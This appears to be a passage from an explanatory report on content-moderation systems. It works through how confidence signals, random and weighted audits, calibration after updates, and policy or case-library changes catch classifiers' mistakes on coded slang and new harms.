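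One hate-speech classifier was built on a multilingual version of BERT but trained only on English texts. Its thresholds were set on separate English texts and left unchanged. It allowed anything with a hate score below 0.031, flagged anything above 0.80 and sent the rest to review.

| Texts and rule | Hateful texts allowed | Harmless texts flagged | All texts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
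| Mixed, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Mixed, review if confidence is below 0.965 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, review if the two versions disagree | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The mixed language often made the classifier less certain, so routing worked to some extent without any extra signal. The disagreement rule then cut the share of hateful texts wrongly allowed from 1.1% to 0.3% and required fewer reviews than the confidence rule, but the confidence rule was better at protecting harmless texts.

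These results depend on the model. Unfamiliar language led to many more automatic mistakes by MetaHateBERT, a classifier that the researchers did not train further. It flagged 2.9% of the harmless English texts but 43.6% of their mixed versions.

The test also supplied the rule with a clean English original of every mixed text, which a platform would not have. A platform would need to translate or rewrite each post, and Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not test that step or measure its cost. For a coded term, this is the hardest step. A translator that does not know "zibs" means "vapes" will probably copy the word into the second version, and the model will allow both versions. An ordinary rewrite of a post that uses "pigeons" as a coded term would still be about birds.

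### Disagreement across sub-questions

A platform can also ask several narrower questions about one post. Yadav asked a System One model whether each comment was toxic and whether it contained six specific features: severe toxicity, obscenity, a threat, an insult, an identity attack or sexual content. The signal is the average entropy of the six answers, where an answer with probability *p* has an entropy of

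−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The binary entropy of an output *p* is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. A sarcastic joke with outputs of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 has an average entropy of 0.63. An advertisement for zibs with six outputs of 0.03 has an average of 0.19, so it would look like one of the clearest posts on the platform.

The signal identified the comments that raters disagreed about most with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the model's ordinary confidence. The model answers all the questions in one call, which costs about $0.000025 per comment. However, the signal scored 0.542 on the cost-of-mistakes measure described earlier, about the same as choosing comments at random and worse than ordinary confidence.

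Yadav also asked whether each comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person. The average entropy of these three answers predicted rater disagreement with an AUROC of only 0.52. The questions seem more relevant to new slang than the original six, but the dataset does not label coded posts, so the test does not show whether the questions can detect them.

The original signal's advantage disappeared on comments from another platform, where raters had looked for hate speech instead of toxicity. Its AUROC there was also 0.52. Yadav's explanation is that the sub-questions have to match the reasons people disagree. They probably wouldn't match for a new category of harm, since nobody has written a question about it yet.

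### Predicting a model's mistakes

A platform can train a second model to combine several signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* does this with ridge regression, a simple method that gives each signal a weight and keeps the weights small. The moderation model can give four answers: yes, no, not enough evidence, or not covered clearly enough by the policy's definitions. The predictor receives the probabilities of these answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose either of the two "inconclusive" answers. It then estimates the chance that the model's decision is right.

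On a set of English texts from OpenAI, the predictor separated GPT-4o-mini's right and wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single probability-based measure. For GPT-4o, the improvement was negligible, from 0.905 to 0.906.

The published scores for GPT-4o-mini let us estimate how many mistakes reviewers would have caught in a test of about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. Reviewers would have read 331 decisions and caught about 117 mistakes if they had used the gap between the two most likely answers to choose what to review. With the predictor, they would have caught nearly as many, about 105, by reading only 148 decisions.

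The paper reports that this cut costs from $132 to $38, but its formula counts the benefit of a caught mistake twice, first by leaving it out of the cost of missed mistakes and then by subtracting its cost again. Counted once, the costs are roughly $207 for the gap, $118 for the predictor and $127 for no review at all, so the predictor is still much better than the gap but only slightly better than no review. Its advantage over no review is small partly because the researchers assume that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, which they price by the customers a business would lose. At that price, a review is worthwhile only if the decision is more likely wrong than right. The comparison would be very different for threats of violence, where a mistake can do more harm than losing customers.

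On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For three open models, the predictor cost about as much as the gap.

Letting a model answer that the policy does not settle a case is promising for new kinds of harm. A model could give this answer for an advertisement for fake concert tickets instead of a confident "no", and the platform would learn that its policy has a gap. The two inconclusive answers reduced costs, most visibly for two Gemini models, although models gave them in less than 5% of cases. But the model has to detect that something is unclear, and an advertisement for zibs looks like an ordinary sale that the policy plainly allows.

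Nobody has shown that this predictor transfers to new harms. The researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same datasets, so the mistakes in the test data resembled those it had learned from. The closest evidence comes from CorrectGuard, whose similar models helped on held-out datasets but were poorly calibrated on them.

The predictor might transfer to a new harm if the model's output shows familiar signs of trouble, such as a narrow gap between two answers or a low stated confidence. It does not read the post itself, which could help it work on unfamiliar subjects but also means it can't distinguish two posts that produce the same signals. If the model allows an advertisement for mugs and one for zibs with the same probabilities, the same stated confidence and no inconclusive answer, the predictor must return the same estimate for both, however many past mistakes it has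 learned from.

### The cost of reviewing unusual posts

Most unusual posts are harmless, so reviewing them all takes a lot of reviewer time. In the earlier example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 2,000 are harmful and use a new term. A good detector marks 90% of those as unusual, along with 5% of all other posts. Reviewers then receive 1,800 of the posts they are looking for and 49,900 others, so they read about 29 posts for each one they find. At 30 seconds a post, this takes about 430 hours a day, or 54 people working eight-hour shifts.

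The detector is still far better than chance, since a random sample would contain one such post in 500. Reviewers would also find familiar kinds of harm among the other posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 2.7% of a random sample of posts on Bluesky, a social network, were unsafe. If unusual posts there were as likely to be unsafe as any others, reviewers would find one unsafe post in about every 37 they read.

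Some of these reviews would go to familiar posts. Liang and colleagues point out that real detectors mistake some familiar items for unfamiliar ones, and so reject decisions that the classifier got right. They prefer to look for likely errors directly, because even a perfect detector would miss the classifier's mistakes on familiar posts.

The delays would also affect some users more than others. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that people who often mix languages could have more of their posts held for review. The same could happen to speakers of any dialect that is rare in the training data.

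Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to monitor the average distance of all posts and investigate when it rises. This would probably miss the 2,000 posts in the example because they are only 0.2% of the total. Coded abuse can increase while the language of a platform as a whole changes only modestly, so *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for updating toxicity classifiers, also monitors narrower groups of posts, such as attacks on particular identities and likely missed harm.

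A platform could also group unusual posts by the unfamiliar word they share and show reviewers a few from each group. A reviewer who recognises "zibs" in one advertisement could then decide many of the others at once. This would not work for the insults that use "pigeons", because they contain no unfamiliar word.

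## Random audits and rapid updates

By checking some automatic decisions at random, people can find harmful posts that neither confidence nor an unfamiliarity score flagged for review, such as the insult about pigeons. Once the platform knows about a new term or harm, it can update the model, but the update may change what the scores mean.

### Labels from doubtful posts only

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a problem called selective sampling. Posts that skip review get no human label, and reviewers' labels train the next version of the model. The model therefore influences which of its mistakes it can learn from.

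In the earlier example of a million posts a day, 2,000 harmful posts used a new term, and 1,700 of them scored below the "allow" threshold. Suppose reviewers see the other 300 and recognise them all as harmful. Recall is 15%, but it appears to be 100% in the platform's records because they count only the harmful posts that reviewers saw. If all 2,000 posts had scored 0.03, the records would not show the term at all.

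A platform that reviews only decisions with confidence below 0.9 also can't check calibration above that threshold, because it has no labels to test whether decisions made with 0.97 confidence are correct 97% of the time. If it fits a temperature to the reviewed posts, it has to assume that the same correction suits the confident ones. Retraining could make the model worse if the platform treats unreviewed posts as correctly decided, because 1,700 harmful posts would become training examples of harmless content.

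Lykouris and Weng propose reserving some reviews for learning. For each type of post, their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for how harmful that type is. If the range is wide enough that the default decision could be a serious mistake, the algorithm puts the post in a special queue, which holds only one post at a time and which reviewers handle first. Lykouris and Weng prove that the loss caused by having to learn shrinks over time.

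The proof assumes that reviewers are always right and that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type stays the same. New slang breaks the second assumption. If the algorithm treats an advertisement for zibs as an ordinary sale, it already has thousands of labels for that type and won't request another. A random audit avoids this problem because the model doesn't affect which posts people check.

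### The size of a random audit

Suppose a model wrongly allows a harmful post in a share *p* of a platform's automatic decisions. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains none of these errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If auditors check 3,000 decisions and find no such errors, the 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore about 0.1%, which still allows for up to 1,000 missed harmful posts per million decisions.

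The same formula gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Harmful posts allowed, per million | Posts to audit | Time at 30 seconds a post |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | about 1,800 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 100 | about 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 10 | about 300,000 | 2,500 hours |

Two people could complete the first row's audit in a day. Auditing for a harm found in one post in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks. A platform could spread these over a month at 1,000 a day, but sellers may have moved on to another word by then.

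These figures assume that auditors recognise the harm. If only one auditor in five knows the word "zibs", the sample has to be five times as large, and a clean sample of 3,000 only rules out a rate above about 0.5%. If no auditor knows it, no sample is large enough. Letting auditors look up odd words and read the replies to a post would probably help, though each check would then take longer than 30 seconds.

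The random sample in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* worked much like an audit of Bluesky. Two researchers labelled each of 1,000 posts, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 27 posts unsafe, while Bluesky's moderation had flagged about six. The paper reports 12% recall for Bluesky's system, although six correct flags out of 27 would be 22%. Either way, the system missed more than three-quarters of the unsafe posts. The comparison uses only labels, so it does not show how many misses were confident errors.

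### Sampling some posts more heavily

An audit finds more if it concentrates on posts that are more likely to matter, such as those that have many views, that users have reported, or that contain a word whose use has recently grown. Suppose a platform automatically allows a million posts, and 20,000 of them contain such a word. These 20,000 include all 1,700 missed advertisements for zibs. The other 980,000 include 980 harmful posts of various kinds. Auditors check 1,000 posts from each group.

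| | Fast-growing word | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the group | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Posts audited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts found, on average | 85 | 1 |
| Posts that each audited post represents | 20 | 980 |
| Estimated harmful posts | 1,700 | 980 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 posts would contain only three or four advertisements for zibs. This sample contains 85, so an auditor who has never heard the word is far more likely to become suspicious.

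The weights in the fourth row correct the estimate. Without them, 86 harmful posts out of 2,000 would give a rate of 4.3%, or 43,000 harmful posts in the million. The weighted estimate is 2,680, which is the true number. The second group's share is still very uncertain because it depends on a single post. If the auditors had happened to find two, that group's estimate would have doubled.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses every day. The method gives each item a weight equal to its views multiplied by a model's risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every item viewed that day some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, the method raised the share of rule-breaking items in the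 sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

However, risk scores are a poor guide to confident errors. An advertisement for zibs that scores 0.03 is about 30 times less likely to be sampled than an obvious violation that scores 0.9 and has the same number of views. If the advertisement is sampled, it counts 30 times as much, so the estimate is right on average but less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the risk scores much less accurate left the estimates unbiased but widened their confidence intervals by 63%. Sampling by views can also miss advertisements meant for a small group of buyers, because they may have few views.

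A language model does most of the labelling in Pinterest's audits, and its mistakes can swamp a rare harm. If the true rate is θ, the model catches a share *r* of violations, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless items, then

measured rate = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

If the true violation rate θ is 0.1%, and the model flags 90% of violations (*r*) and 0.1% of harmless content (*f*), the measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. A platform that knows *r* and *f* can solve the equation for θ, and Pinterest has people check a random part of the sample to estimate both. But if these reviewers and the model both misread the slang word "zibs", the estimate of *r* will be too high. Pinterest's specialists also look for emerging threats among widely viewed violations that recur in the samples, but this method finds only threats that the labelling model has flagged. The published evaluation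 covers the labelling model's decisions but not its stated confidence in them.

### Old labels and new data

Because audits cost money, a platform may want to use last month's labels to estimate this month's harm. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain what has to stay the same for this to work. The platform first labels a sample and works out the calibration curve, which is the share of harmful posts at each score. It then scores the new posts and makes one of two assumptions about what has not changed.

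The first assumption is that the curve has not changed, so a post scored 0.3 is as likely to be harmful as before. The platform applies the old curve to the new scores and adds up the probabilities. The second assumption is that harmful and harmless posts each get the same spread of scores as before. Under the second assumption, the platform looks for the mix of the two spreads that best matches the new scores. This assumption suits the earlier flood example, in which fake appeals became more common but kept their wording.

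Choosing the wrong assumption can produce large errors. In one simulation by Wu and Resnick, the share of positive items rose from 20% to 60% while the spread of scores within each class stayed the same. With a weak classifier, assuming a stable spread gave an estimate of 60.5%, while assuming a stable calibration curve gave 23.9%. In another simulation, the calibration curve stayed the same and the true share was 33.4%. Assuming a stable curve gave 33.3%, while assuming a stable spread gave 98.0%. The wrong assumption led to much smaller errors with stronger classifiers, giving estimates of 52.6% and 63.1% when the true share was about 60% in both cases.

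A new code word breaks both assumptions. In the invented figures below, sellers replace "vapes" with "zibs" in 1,700 advertisements, and nothing else changes.

| | Low-scoring posts | Harmful | High-scoring posts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 990,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| This month | 991,700 | 2,690 | 8,300 | 7,300 |

Each month has 9,990 harmful posts. This month's estimate is about 8,460 under the first assumption and about 8,100 under the second. Both estimates suggest that harm has fallen by 15% or more, when sellers have only become better at hiding it. A manager could easily credit the moderation model for the apparent improvement.

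Wu and Resnick advise labelling a second sample from the new data to see which property stayed the same. A random audit provides that sample. They also suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption that makes the classifiers' estimates agree, but this would not reveal a word that both get wrong.

### Learning about new harms from users

Platforms can also learn about new harms from what people write about their experiences. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of harm from AI. The model selected about 575,000 posts, extracted short descriptions of the harms, merged similar ones, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

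Rowe and colleagues did not find one subcategory, grief over the loss of an AI companion, in any of the expert lists they reviewed. Posts about it surged when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and again when it retired the model for good in February 2026. The change was visible in the data within days. A moderation team could search complaints and support requests in the same way.

This works best when victims know they have been harmed and want to talk about it. People who bought fake concert tickets will probably complain, but people who bought zibs have less reason to, since they got what they wanted. Ranking descriptions by how common they are also makes rare harms easier to miss. Rowe and colleagues found that posts on several risks from an expert list were too infrequent to get their own category.

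Their check of the first search shows why sampling weights matter. They reviewed 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected, and reported a recall of 0.97, which is consistent with 35 correct selections and one wrong rejection (35/36). But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, for a recall of about 0.80. This estimate is rough because it depends on one wrong rejection.

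Rowe and colleagues told the model to assign a category only if it was at least 70% certain, and 89% of the assigned labels in a sample of 60 posts were correct. This single figure does not show whether labels were more often correct when the model was more certain.

### Adding examples or rewriting the policy

The quickest update is to put a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on YouTube videos, half of them harmful. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, correctly classified about 69% of the videos from their titles alone. Its accuracy was 78.2% with eight examples in the prompt and 78.1% with 14. Domain experts reached 91%.

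The method chooses examples for each video by their similarity to it, so a platform needs a larger pool of labelled posts to choose from. Bonagiri and colleagues also used a fixed dataset and say that emerging harms remain an open question. They measured accuracy and F1 but did not test whether the model had low confidence when it still made mistakes.

A platform can instead rewrite the policy that the model receives. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared using a written policy with using past decisions on random Bluesky posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of past decisions, but the sample had only 27 unsafe posts, too few to distinguish the two scores. Using past decisions cost about three times as much.

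Detailed rules helped more than general principles. Adding detailed rules to the bare list of categories roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate. This suggests that a rule against "advertisements for zibs, a name for vapes" would work better than one against "advertisements for banned products under any name". The study compared labels and did not measure confidence before and after a policy change.

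### Relabelling past cases

A third option is to keep a library of past decisions and change their labels when the rules change. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system of this kind for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. One model turns each post into a structured summary that keeps its most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its label if the new post is close enough. The post gets the label with the most votes. If no case is close enough, the post goes to a reviewer.

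Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Precision and recall, old policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
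| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also sees retrieved examples | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |
| Prompt with examples that keep their old labels | 64.9%, 64.9% | 54.1%, 53.8% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points without any retraining, but if the affected posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in its library needed new labels. The test also covers only a known change to the rules, not a new coded term.

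The voting rule could make a new term slow to take effect. Suppose moderators add one advertisement for zibs to the library. The next such advertisement might retrieve that case and 15 ordinary sales, and if all are close enough, "safe" wins 15 to one. The moderators would have to add more examples or raise the thresholds of the ordinary sales. Lu and colleagues advise against filling the library with near-duplicates, but a few dozen among 40,000 cases would probably do little harm.

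Old mistakes can also enter the library. The system collects its recent decisions in batches, and a batch becomes eligible for the library once moderators agree with at least 95% of a sample from it. If 2% of a batch consists of advertisements for zibs labelled "safe", the batch can pass this check even if the moderators know what the word means. Those cases would then count toward allowing the next advertisement.

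Lu and colleagues report label accuracy but not calibration or the share of posts sent to reviewers. Their scoring counts a post sent to review as a miss, so the recall figures imply that the system decided at least 74% of posts itself under the new policy. The vote margin could serve as a confidence score, since 16 to 0 looks safer than 9 to 7. But examples of ordinary sales could still produce a unanimous vote to allow an advertisement for zibs.

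### Measuring confidence again after an update

None of these three tests shows whether confidence scores can still be used to identify mistakes after an update. An update can change what a score means even if it improves the model. In May 2022, Google's Perspective API began returning much lower toxicity scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick scored the same labelled comments with the old and new versions and found that any given score now meant a higher probability of toxicity. A site that kept its old removal threshold would have started leaving up comments that it used to remove. The study measured calibration directly, but on ordinary news comments instead of new slang.

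After adding "zibs" to a prompt, policy or library, a platform could test the new version on labelled advertisements for zibs, harmless posts that mention the word (such as a parent asking what it means), and a random sample of other posts. It would need to record coverage and selective risk for each group, using the thresholds it plans to keep.

The audit formula also gives a minimum size for this test. If 60 automatic decisions about zibs contain no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. The 60 posts should come from different sellers and use different wording. The random audits also have to continue, because sellers whose posts start to disappear will probably look for another word.
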